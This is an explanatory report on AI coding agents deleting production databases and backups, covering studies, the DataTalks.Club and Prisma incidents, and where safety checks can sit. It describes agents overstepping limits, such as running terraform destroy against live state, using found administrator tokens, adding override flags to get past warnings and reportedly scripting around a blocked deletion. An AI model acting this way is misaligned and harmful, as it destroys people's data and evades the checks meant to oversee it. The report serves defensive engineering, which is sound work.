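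The study's flags can miss many destructive steps, as the database recovery job shows. The changes that the agent needed to recover were in a separate log file, and opening the database before copying that file could trigger automatic housekeeping that discarded them. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once, but only two combinations have a flag for destructive file actions. A search for dangerous commands can easily miss the mistake because opening a database to inspect it looks harmless.

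### Agents and people compared

People also delete things by mistake, so the rates for agents need a human comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) offers one for pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before accepting. It covers 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure files, mostly for Terraform, between January 2025 and May 2026.

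The researchers separated agents into two groups. A disclosed agent opened the pull request from its own account or left a visible signature on it. A silent agent worked under another account, usually a developer's, and left traces only in the individual code changes. The researchers then used a language model to label 231,151 of the pull requests and corrected the percentages using a sample that a person had checked.

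| Share of pull requests | People | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy or replace a resource that holds data (tentative) | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Broaden permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Create new infrastructure | 21.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% |

In these figures, agents propose fewer destructive changes than people, while silent agents broaden permissions more often than people do. The evidence for both differences is weak. Barrak and colleagues required at least ten examples of a label in their accuracy test before drawing conclusions from it. The destructive label had only three, so they mark it as tentative. The permissions label passed the test, but they say the difference between silent agents and people is not established.

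Agents' lower rate of destructive changes, if real, may reflect the jobs they get. Disclosed agents spend more of their time creating new infrastructure, where there is often nothing to destroy. Among agents' pull requests, 2.5 per cent of those that create infrastructure have the destructive label, compared with 27.9 per cent of those that remove it. In many of the removals, somebody presumably wanted the data deleted, but the label doesn't separate requested deletions from unrequested ones. The group labelled as people may also include agents that left no trace.

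A pull request also lets someone notice a deletion before it happens, a chance PocketOS didn't have. The study therefore gives little evidence about agents that act directly on live systems. If silent agents do broaden permissions more often, that could matter more in the long run, because later mistakes by agents or people would affect more systems and data.

### Small rates over many tasks

A rate that looks negligible for one task can matter to a company that runs thousands. Suppose an agent takes an unrequested destructive step in a fraction r of its tasks, and that the result of one task doesn't affect the next. The chance of completing one task without such a step is 1 − r, and the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one destructive step is therefore:

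1 − (1 − r)^n

As an illustration, if r is 0.0001, or one task in 10,000, and n is 10,000, the chance of at least one destructive step is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Fifty developers who each give an agent ten tasks a day would reach 10,000 tasks in 20 working days. If the agent made the mistake a tenth as often, the chance over the same number of tasks would still be about 9.5 per cent. None of the four studies measured r. The formula gives the chance of a destructive step, not of permanent data loss, which a gate or an independent backup can prevent without changing r.

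Real tasks aren't fully independent either. Tang and colleagues found problems in 51.9 per cent of sessions that followed a problem session in the same repository, compared with 33.6 per cent of other sessions. If destructive steps cluster in the same way, fewer companies will have one than the formula implies, but those that do are more likely to have another.

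## How infrastructure interfaces turn a mistake into a deletion

A command proposed by the model must pass through the agent software, and often a command-line client, to the server that controls the storage before it can delete anything. A check can run at any of these points, but its location determines what information it can use and which callers it covers.

| Place | Information available there | Callers it binds | What never passes through it |
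|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task, the rules and the conversation | None, because the model can fail to follow it | Every action, since the prompt blocks nothing |
| Agent software | The tool's name and inputs, such as the text of a shell command | Agents running in that software | Whatever a script does after it starts, and requests from other software |
| Command-line client | The command, its settings and sometimes a list of planned changes | Anyone using that client | Requests sent straight to the API or through another client |
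| API server | The token, the operation and the resource's identifier | Every caller of that API | Requests through a separate interface, and queries sent directly to a database |
| Storage service | The disk or copy that is about to go | Every caller, if all interfaces lead there | Deletions inside a disk, which look like ordinary writes |

Checks made where the most information about the task is available apply to the fewest callers. The PocketOS request to Railway's API, for instance, did not show that the agent was supposed to be working in staging. The storage service can stop any caller from removing a disk, but only the database's own permissions can stop a query that empties the tables on it.

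*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines this trade-off by listing 15 routes from an agent's decision to its effect and working out which ones a check could inspect from different positions. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives the full content of each tool request but misses anything the agent does by another route. A monitor in the operating system's kernel, the core that programs rely on to use files and the network, catches nearly everything but doesn't record what the messages contain. It could log that an agent had contacted a cloud provider without showing whether the request was to list a disk or delete it. The test workload used only four of the 15 routes, so much of this comparison rests on analysis rather than testing.

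### Rules in the prompt

Developers often put an agent's rules in a file in the project folder, which the agent software adds to the prompt. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with a gate. He registered his hypotheses and analysis code before the test, wrote a one-page rules file, and turned off the agents' permission prompts. Three coding agents then worked on small projects containing temptations to break the rules. One temptation resembled the PocketOS case: an expired credential lay near a token with broad powers, and the service accepted an administrator's request that destroyed data. In most runs, a filter in front of the service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

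Agents tried to send a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked all five. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times, and the service rejected three of them.

The rules may have had some effect. The agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found in the project in all five runs without the rules file, but tried this in only one of five runs with it. In that run, it took an administrator's token from a backup file and sent it with the destructive request, and only the gate prevented the damage. Five runs of each kind are too few to measure how well the rules work. An error in Dhuri's script also left the gate on in every run at these boundaries with the rules file or with no file, so he couldn't compare these results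 with runs without the gate.

Dhuri's file also contained two rules that conflicted. One required keys that let a service recognise a repeated request, and under the other the agent had to do exactly what the task required. Three agents left the keys out because the tasks didn't mention them. Codex CLI added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. A rule such as "never delete anything in production" can conflict with "fix the login error" in the same way, and which one the agent follows depends on the model.

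An agent may also never read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects with policies for AI contributors. The agents opened the main policy file in 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations came from runs in which they hadn't opened it. Quoting a disclosure rule to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its compliance from 37 to 77 per cent. But no agent followed the rule that required it to hand work over, even with a reminder or quotation. Some samples were very small, and a result of 0 in 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as 11.6 per cent.

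Long sessions increase the risk because instructions given at the start lose influence as tool outputs pile up, according to Bui (2026) in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, which describes a coding agent called OpenDev. The effect was consistent in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so at first and later stop. OpenDev now inserts short reminders just before the decisions they concern. Bui gives no rates for this, and the model can still fail to follow a reminder.

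### Checks in the agent software and the client

OpenDev also has checks written in ordinary code. It can withhold tools from an agent, ask the user for approval, reject dangerous inputs, and run the user's own script before each tool call. If that script blocks the call, the model can't override it. A few rules against especially destructive commands stay on even when the user has turned on automatic approval for everything. Bui prefers withholding a tool to blocking its use, which suits an agent that only reads and plans but helps less with one that has a shell.

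*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that compares each proposed tool call with a formal policy before the call takes effect. In a benchmark with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. Telling the agent which rule it had broken kept its task success rate about the same. The result depends on calls passing through the checker and on the policy describing the danger correctly.

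The command-line client is another place for a check, and Prisma, a database toolkit, has put one there. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the company, says that when Prisma's client detects an agent, it blocks the client's most destructive commands until a person consents. In July, Prisma (2026) extended the check to a command that can discard data while changing a database's structure. The check stops an agent only if the client detects it and the agent can't supply the consent itself.

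Madden is sceptical of ordinary warnings because when a client stops a command that might lose data, the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may add it. He cites a case in which a request about one field led to the loss of 87 tables because the project's settings pointed to production. He also concedes that no client can stop a program with the database's credentials from connecting directly.

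Restricting one route to a database can create false confidence about the others. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a company whose automated pipeline could run only two safe database commands in production. The agent that wiped the database was working outside the pipeline, so those restrictions didn't apply. It had picked up the production database's address from a settings file without looking for it.

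### How Terraform works out what to delete

Even a check that examines every command can miss the danger if the target is stored somewhere else. Terraform works this way. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) calls it a declarative tool, meaning that the user describes the desired result and the software works out the steps. Its main parts are:

- **Configuration:** text files that describe the resources that should exist, such as a database and a web server.
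- **State file:** a record that links each resource in the configuration to a real one, using the cloud provider's identifier.
- **Plan:** a command that compares the configuration with the state file and the real resources listed in it, then shows what Terraform would create, change or delete.
- **Apply:** a command that carries out the planned changes.
- **Destroy:** a command that deletes the resources Terraform manages, which it finds through the state file.

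Terraform's `apply` and `destroy` commands normally show the planned changes and wait for the user to type "yes". Automated scripts have no user to type it, so Terraform also lets the caller skip the confirmation.

Suppose the imaginary booking site from earlier keeps its database and web server in Terraform. Stripped to the essentials, its state file might look like this:

```
{
  "resources": [
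    {"type": "database", "name": "bookings", "id": "db-100"},
    {"type": "server",   "name": "website",  "id": "srv-200"}
  ]
}
```

The founder buys a new laptop and copies the configuration but forgets the state file. Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources missing from its state file, so it plans to create a second database and a second server. If she applies that plan, Terraform writes a new state file that lists the duplicates, db-101 and srv-201. She can safely remove them with destroy, as long as nobody replaces the new state file first.

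| State file in the folder | What plan proposes | What destroy deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with db-100 and srv-200 | No changes | The live database and server |
| None | A new database and server | Nothing |
| The new one, with db-101 and srv-201 | No changes | The duplicates |
| The original, copied over the new one | No changes | The live database and server, leaving the duplicates |

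The founder would type the same destroy command in both of the last two rows, so a filter that examines only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases. The list of planned deletions distinguishes them because it names the resources. The cloud provider's API can too, because it receives their identifiers, but it would still need some way to identify db-100 as the one to protect.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

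On 26 February 2026, a mix-up of this kind involving Anthropic's agent Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, who writes his newsletter as alexeyondata, described the incident there in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and gave more detail in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

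Grigorev was moving another of his websites, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude Code advised him to give the site a separate Terraform setup, but he added it to the one that ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a network. Any Terraform mistake on the new site could then affect the courses too.

At about 10 p.m. he began the deployment from a new computer. Terraform's state file was still on his old computer, not in online storage as he thought, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. He told Rootly that the plan had about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. By the time he noticed, Claude Code was already applying the plan, because he was running it in a mode that skips permission requests. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

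He then asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line client. In the interview he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and moved the archive to his new computer. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones.

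The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates and ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. The command would have been sensible with the state file the agent had replaced, but with the old one it deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

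Grigorev discovered the damage at about 11 p.m., when the course site wouldn't load. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He expected to restore it from the automated snapshot taken at 2 a.m., but the snapshots had disappeared along with the database. AWS's event log still had a record of the 2 a.m. snapshot, but he couldn't open the snapshot itself.

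At around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. Support replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account. After a phone call, support passed the case to an internal team. AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev rebuilt the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

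While he waited, he began changing his setup:

- He moved the state file to shared online storage, so that a new computer wouldn't start without it.
- He created backups outside Terraform's control and turned on protection against deletion, both in Terraform and in AWS.
- He set up a nightly job that builds a database from the latest automated backup and runs a query to check that it works.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

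He also told Rootly that he had given the new site its own Terraform project. Moving the state file fixes only the first mistake of the evening, because a destroy command run with the correct production state still deletes production. He had also relied on backups without ever testing the whole recovery, and the restore test addresses that weakness.

### Whether his approval counted

A fair objection is that Grigorev approved the steps. He chose the permission-skipping mode, rejected the agent's advice about separate setups, and let the destroy command run. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) criticises the wide permissions he gave the agent. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and he told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude.

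His two accounts differ on the approval. In the newsletter, the agent announces that it will run destroy and he doesn't stop it, while in the interview it suggests the command and he agrees. In either case, the software let the agent run the command without his approval, so the approval wasn't a safeguard. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code can require permission for chosen actions, but that some programmers prefer to let it work alone to save time.

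He also thought he was agreeing to remove duplicates, and he couldn't tell from the word "destroy" that the agent had changed the state file. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into that folder and then run the command. A list of the resources to be destroyed would have included the course database. He had noticed the first mistake from a similar list an hour earlier, though too late to prevent all of it.

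The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that asking a person is enough. The approval needs to cover a specific list of resources, and the software has to wait for it. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply exactly that plan, and it rejects the saved plan if the state has changed since. Saved plans would have helped Grigorev only if the agent had been unable to run an unsaved plan.

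Grigorev goes further and argues that an agent shouldn't be able to reach production at all. He told Rootly about a Twitter post in which a coding agent, blocked from running a deletion command, achieved the same result with a script. The story is second-hand, but it fits the limits of text filters. He still keeps everything in one AWS account because he considers separate accounts excessive for someone working alone, and he accepts the remaining risk.

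### A comparison that emptied a database

A command can also be destructive without an alarming name. On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly reset the live database of a personal web project while repairing its structure. The developer said in a short, angry Reddit post that the agent had wiped the database within ten minutes. The technical explanation comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) and from press reports based on the developer's account. No independent examination of the session has confirmed that explanation.

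The project used Prisma to manage its migrations, the recorded changes to a database's structure. To work out what the structure should be, older versions of Prisma replay all the migrations in a disposable "shadow database". As Madden explains, Prisma empties that database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt, on the assumption that the contents don't matter. Some hosting companies don't let Prisma create the shadow database automatically, so the user has to supply the address of one.

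*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent gave the production database's address to `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma treated production as disposable, cleared all 22 tables, and began rebuilding them from an outdated migrations folder. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. The project also lost its user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

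Antipov writes that the agent then stopped and told the developer what had happened, and that backups and other sources saved part of the data. According to the incident database, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

If the reports are correct, this failure closely resembles the one at DataTalks.Club. In both cases, the command was suitable for the job but used the wrong target, set by a database address in one case and a state file in the other. A filter for words such as "delete" or "destroy" would not have blocked the comparison. A lock on the disk wouldn't have helped either, because the disk was never deleted. The database server could have blocked the deletion if the agent's account had lacked permission to drop tables, but the developer had given it full access to production.

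### Interfaces made for agents

A raw interface carries out any authenticated request at once. That suits a deployment script that somebody has already tested, but an agent composes new requests as it goes, so some companies now offer agents narrower interfaces. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway promoted its own, including a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and the Railway Agent, an assistant built into its dashboard. The first column below gives Railway's own claims, from Abdelwahab.

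| Feature | What it could prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP server offers a fixed set of predefined tools | Operations that aren't on the list | Misuse of any destructive tool on the list |
| The MCP server uses short-lived tokens, with none saved to disk, for projects the user selects | An agent finding an old, powerful token in a file | Mistakes made while the token is valid, within the selected projects |
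| The Railway Agent stages destructive operations for the user to review | A deletion taking effect as soon as the model proposes it | Approval by someone who doesn't read the changes |

The new interface's predefined tools protect production only if the agent has no other way to reach it. They limit what an agent can do through the MCP server, but a coding agent with a shell may also have Railway's command-line client, or find a token that someone saved earlier. Abdelwahab's claim that the tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

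Two other Railway features sound more protective than they are. "Agent Skills" are instructions that teach an agent how the platform works, so, like a rules file, they are only advice. "Guardrails" do restrict team members who aren't administrators, but the two that Abdelwahab lists cover public web domains and network connections, not deletion.

A customer's complaint casts some doubt on the staged changes. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, apparently from around March 2026, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo describes asking the built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent allegedly deleted the PostgreSQL database and its disk, then set up a new database with an empty disk. The user says the lost disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database.

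Nobody has verified this report. The thread has no reply from Railway, and the user marked it as solved without saying whether the data was recovered. The agent may have acted without a review, or the user may have deployed the agent's staged changes without noticing the deletion. Railway may also have added the review step later, since the complaint seems to predate Abdelwahab's description. A record of who approved the deletion and what list of changes they saw would distinguish these possibilities.

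Prisma has instead removed dangerous operations from its tools. Madden says Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database, and calculates migrations without connecting to a database. Its command for updating a development database can still delete data, but consent covers only the deletions in the current plan. Each migration also records the version of the database structure it requires, and will not run on any other version. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the design directly addresses the July failure, in which a planning command could erase its target.

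In July, Madden announced a planned service for agents that would otherwise hold the production password. It would run migrations on Prisma's side, so neither the developer nor the agent would need permission to alter the production database. The agent would have only a token for requesting a migration, and the service would take a backup before running it.

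## Why one credential can remove both live data and backups

At PocketOS and at DataTalks.Club, one command deleted the live database and left the founder with no recent backup he could open. George Gerchow, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, counts this among the scariest details of the PocketOS case. He says in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) that "the same API surface that gave the agent its power also held the backups."

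A backup can disappear with the original for three separate reasons, and repairing one of them may do nothing about the others.

### Nested, tied and exposed copies

A nested copy is stored inside the thing it copies. Suppose the booking site's server exports the database every night to a folder on the database's own disk. The export will help if somebody deletes a month of lessons by mistake, but deleting the disk would delete the export too.

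A tied copy is stored separately from the original, but the provider's software deletes it when the original is deleted, even if the hardware holding the copy is working. For example, Amazon's RDS, a service that runs databases for customers, keeps automated backups in S3, Amazon's separate file storage. According to AWS, RDS deletes these backups along with the database unless the customer chooses to retain them.

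An exposed backup remains after the live data is deleted, but the same credential can delete it with a second request. An agent told to clear out everything belonging to an old website might well send that request.

The dispute over PocketOS's backups is partly about which kind they were, since Crane describes nested copies and Railway's "cascading delete" suggests tied ones.

### Telling them apart

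A team can find out which kind it has by testing a small, disposable database in an account that holds nothing valuable. The team adds a few records, makes a copy the way production does, and tries each of the following steps on a fresh setup.

| Step | Nested | Tied | Exposed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the disk's contents from inside the server | Copy lost | Copy survives | Copy survives | Copy survives |
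| Delete the original through the API, with default settings | Copy lost | Copy lost | Copy survives | Copy survives |
| Check whether the same credential may delete the copy | Already lost | Usually yes | Yes | No |

The erasure has to happen inside the server, where the provider sees only ordinary writes, because a provider's own "wipe" command may also remove tied copies. Railway warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but that doesn't show whether those backups are tied copies.

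A copy should count as surviving only if somebody has restored it. An entry in a log isn't enough, as Grigorev found at DataTalks.Club.

A credential's permissions show whether it can delete backups, so checking doesn't require deleting anything. AWS has a separate permission for deleting disk snapshots and gives an example of a policy that denies it. Such a policy protects a snapshot only from credentials that can't change the policy. If another account owns the snapshot, the customer's account can't delete it at all.

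### What an ordinary delete request removes

The defaults below come from AWS and Google Cloud documentation as of October 2026, including AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. Cloud SQL is Google's counterpart to Amazon RDS.

| Copy | After an ordinary request to delete the original | How long it lasts after that |
|---|---|---|
| RDS automated backups | Gone, except any replicated to another region | If the caller keeps them, for the retention period in force at the deletion |
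| RDS final snapshot | Exists only if the caller asked for one | Until somebody deletes it |
| RDS manual snapshots | Still there | Until somebody deletes them |
| Cloud SQL automated and on-demand backups | Gone, unless the customer chose to retain them | Automated ones expire one per day; on-demand ones stay until somebody deletes them |
| Cloud SQL final backup | Exists only if a setting or the caller asked for one | 30 days by default |
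| Google disks: instant snapshots | Gone | – |
| Google disks: standard and archive snapshots | Still there | Until a person or a schedule deletes them |
| Amazon S3 file versions, with versioning on | Still there, including the one just "deleted" | Until a person or a cleanup rule deletes them |

A program that deletes an Amazon RDS database must either name a final snapshot or explicitly skip it, according to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference page for the API request. The setting for automated backups is optional, and if the request omits it, RDS removes those backups immediately.

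The sample request on that page skips the final snapshot and includes no setting for automated backups. Anyone who ran it with the name of a real database would lose the database and its automated backups in that region. They could recover only from manual snapshots or copies in other regions, if they had made any.

RDS also can't take a final snapshot of a database that has failed, which is one of the cases where an agent is most likely to delete it. RDS will then delete the database only if the caller skips the snapshot. An agent repairing a failed database could therefore request a final snapshot, get an error, retry without one, and delete the database.

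AWS's *Deleting a DB snapshot for Amazon RDS* explains that setting a database's backup retention period to 0 deletes its automated snapshots while the database keeps running. This could look like an ordinary settings change to an agent trying to reduce a storage bill.

In November 2018, AWS introduced an option to keep automated backups after a database is deleted. *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) presents it as protection against accidental deletion. API requests still remove the backups by default. This suits deliberate deletions, since customers who delete a database often want its data gone and don't want to keep paying for backups. But it is a poor default for accidental deletions because the backups are removed along with the database.

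Backups that a user chooses to retain are not deleted along with the database, but they can still be deleted separately. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* describes a command for doing this. In the dashboard, the user must type "delete me" first. Retained backups also expire, so AWS strongly recommends taking a final snapshot as well.

A manual snapshot in Amazon RDS survives the deletion of its database, but an on-demand backup in Google Cloud SQL, which is also made by hand, doesn't by default. A person or model that applies the RDS rule to Cloud SQL will wrongly predict that the backup survives.

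Google's dashboard has more safeguards against deletion than a bare API request. Google Cloud's *Delete instances* says the dashboard preselects a final backup and makes the user type the database's name. The API example names only the project and the database. Cloud SQL then takes a final backup only if someone had already turned that on in the database's settings.

Cloud SQL keeps standard backups in the same project as the database. Deleting the project also deletes these backups, even those a customer has chosen to retain, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview*. Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups* shows that a single request to the API that manages the database can also delete a standard backup, and Google says nobody can recover a retained backup after that. Google also offers "enhanced" backups, which it keeps in a separate project with an enforced retention period.

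Both companies may be able to recover a deleted database if the customer asks in time. AWS says recovery might be possible for up to six days after the deletion request, and Google accepts recovery requests for four days. Neither promises success, so a team shouldn't count this as a backup.

Other providers also tie backups to the database. Huawei Cloud's *Will the Backup Data File Be Retained After the RDS DB Instance* states that the backup file is not retained after the instance is deleted, and advises customers to make a manual backup first.

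**Disks.** Google sells several types of disk snapshot under similar names. It recommends instant snapshots for recovering quickly from user error, but they are deleted with the disk, so they can't help if the error was deleting the disk. Standard and archive snapshots survive the disk's deletion, but a credential with the right permission can still delete them separately.

Deleting an Amazon disk does not affect its snapshots, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot*, but an agent that deleted the disk by mistake could delete each snapshot with one more command. Amazon's Recycle Bin can keep deleted disks and snapshots for a while, but only if the customer has set up a rule that matches them. Without one, a deleted disk's data is gone, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026).

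**Versioned files.** Amazon S3 stores files in containers called buckets. If a bucket has versioning on, S3 keeps the old version whenever somebody replaces or deletes a file. An ordinary delete request only adds a "delete marker", which hides the file, and AWS states that such a request can't permanently delete it. AWS recommends versioning to protect against accidental deletion, and it works well against a single careless request.

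The old versions are still exposed, though, because a request that includes a version's ID permanently deletes that version. A customer can also write a cleanup rule that removes old versions automatically, as AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes. If an agent writes such a rule to save money, the rule may not delete anything until weeks later.

Suspending versioning weakens the protection. S3 gives files stored during the suspension a "null" version. According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, an ordinary delete request permanently deletes that version and leaves a delete marker in its place. Versions stored before the suspension remain.

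### Replicas copy the deletion too

A replica is a second copy of the data that software keeps up to date, usually on other hardware. If a drive fails or a data centre burns down, the replica still has the data. But the software also copies deletions, because they are valid changes like any other. For example, MinIO, a program for running S3-style storage on one's own servers, repeats every deletion from one site at all the others when site replication is on, according to Pigsty's *Object Deletion*.

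RDS is a partial exception. If someone deletes a database that has a read replica in the same region, RDS turns the replica into a standalone database, and the data survives. That wouldn't help against a query that emptied a table, because the replica would normally copy the change moments later. Cloud SQL doesn't let anyone delete a database until its replicas are gone, which gives an agent a reason to delete the replicas first.

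Snapshots protect better against a bad query because they keep the older data, but storing a snapshot in more places doesn't protect it from a credential that has permission to delete it. Google stores each standard snapshot in several locations and automatically checks for corruption so that the snapshot can survive an outage. The API still treats these copies as one object with one name, and Google lists among the product's limitations that customers can't recover deleted snapshots.

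Adding hardware therefore makes the data safer from hardware failure without changing how many requests it takes to delete everything.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its live data. Call this p. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance, q, that the backup turns out to be missing or unusable when the company needs it. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the chance of losing both in a year is:

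pq = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Now suppose that some of the events that destroy the live data also destroy the backup. Let β (beta) be the fraction of live losses that do this. The chance of losing both becomes:

βp + (1 − β)pq

The first term covers events that take both at once. The second covers the remaining losses, after which the backup may still turn out to be bad for some unrelated reason. If β is 0.1, the result is:

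0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 + 0.00009 = 0.00109

That is about one in 917, or about eleven times the figure for independent losses. Nine in ten live losses still leave the backup intact. All three inputs are illustrative, not measured.

The formula adapts the beta-factor model from reliability engineering, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for safety systems in nuclear plants. The usual version assumes identical components, and β is the share of each component's failures that affect all of them together, known as common-cause failures. The version here treats the live data and the backup differently because losing a backup doesn't normally endanger the live data.

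The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00109 |
| Make the backup half as likely to fail by itself (q = 0.005) | 0.001045 |
| Add a second backup that the same events would destroy | About 0.001001 |
| Halve the share of events that take both (β = 0.05) | 0.000595 |
| Remove the shared cause altogether (β = 0) | 0.0001 |

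Adding a second backup in the same account lowers the risk by only about 8 per cent, even if the two backups never fail together for unrelated reasons. Halving β lowers it by about 45 per cent.

β depends on what threatens the data as well as on how the company stores it. A tied snapshot is useful after a bad query and useless after somebody deletes the database. If agents with broad tokens start to cause a larger share of a company's losses, β can rise even though nobody has changed the backups.

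### A lost television season

A backup can also fail for reasons unrelated to a shared credential. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

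The agent's role is disputed. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* ("AI agent deleted the edited season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge") reports that the broadcaster TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and later that day TV4 blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". The human factor might include a person giving an agent too much access, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

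The backup failure is better supported. Lindqvist said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup hadn't worked, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she blamed a failed backup system along with human factors. TechRadar asked both companies for an explanation but had no answer when it published *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The backup may have stopped working weeks earlier, which would fall under q, or the deletion may have erased it too, which would fall under β.

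The raw footage survived, so the editors can rebuild the season, but Aftonbladet reports that several hundred days of work are gone. The footage could not replace a copy of the finished work.

### What the 3-2-1 rule leaves out

The best-known advice on keeping backups separate is the 3-2-1 rule, which recommends three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage media, with one copy off-site. The rule is usually credited to the photographer Peter Krogh and his book on managing digital images, *The DAM Book*. US-CERT, then the American government's computer emergency team, recommended it to the public in its 2012 paper *Data Backup Options*.

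The 3-2-1 backup rule protects against physical accidents but doesn't address who is allowed to delete the copies. A spare copy helps when a drive fails, a second kind of media helps when a fault affects everything of one type, and an off-site copy helps when the building burns down.

The imaginary booking site could follow the rule and still lose all its data through one token. It might have a live database on a cloud disk, a snapshot of that disk, and an export in file storage in another region. That makes three copies on two kinds of storage, and one of the copies is hundreds of miles away. Someone using a token with full access to the account can delete all three from a laptop.

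When Krogh was writing, an off-site copy was often a hard drive or tape in another building, which no token could delete. People who followed the rule therefore automatically kept control of the copies separate from control of the live data. They can lose that separation when the off-site copy is in another region of the same cloud account.

Official advice on ransomware is more relevant to this problem because attackers who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment also look for backups to destroy. The *#StopRansomware Guide*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends keeping offline, encrypted backups and testing them regularly. No credential can delete data on a disconnected drive, whether it is used by an attacker or by an agent acting in error. The drive loses that protection whenever somebody connects it to update the backup, and the backup is only as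 recent as the last connection.

The backup company Veeam promotes a longer rule, 3-2-1-1-0. The extra 1 is a copy that is offline or on write-once storage, and the 0 stands for no errors in recovery tests. In the formula, the extra copy reduces β and the tests reduce q.

CISA's guide also suggests using more than one cloud provider, in case an attack affects all of a customer's accounts with one of them. A second provider helps much less if an agent can read the tokens for both from the same settings file, because the agent may then be able to delete the copies at both.

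## Drawing the dependency graph of an agent system

A team has to combine facts it normally keeps in separate places to work out which copies of its data an agent could delete. These facts include the agent's code and settings, the files the agent can read, the cloud provider's permission rules and the backup schedule. A dependency graph shows these facts in one diagram, with agents, tools, credentials and resources as nodes and arrows between them.

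A six-person company could draw its graph on a whiteboard. Larger systems have too many parts and change too often for that, so researchers have written programs that recover some of the graph automatically. Each program described here covers only part of the chain from the model to the backups.

### What AgentFlow reads from source code

Many developers build agents with a framework, a code library that supplies the agent loop and lets them declare tools, prompts and handovers between agents. These declarations are hard for ordinary code analysis to follow. For example, the line `tools=[send_email]` gives the framework a list of tools that the model may call later. Because the line itself doesn't call the email tool, a program that looks only for function calls will find no link between the agent and the tool.

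Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, describe a program that recovers these links from source code without running the agent. It sorts the parts of an agent system into six types of node:

| Node | What it represents | In the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A unit in which a model decides what to do next | ResearchAgent and OpsAgent |
| Prompt | Instructions that set the agent's role and task | Each agent's instructions |
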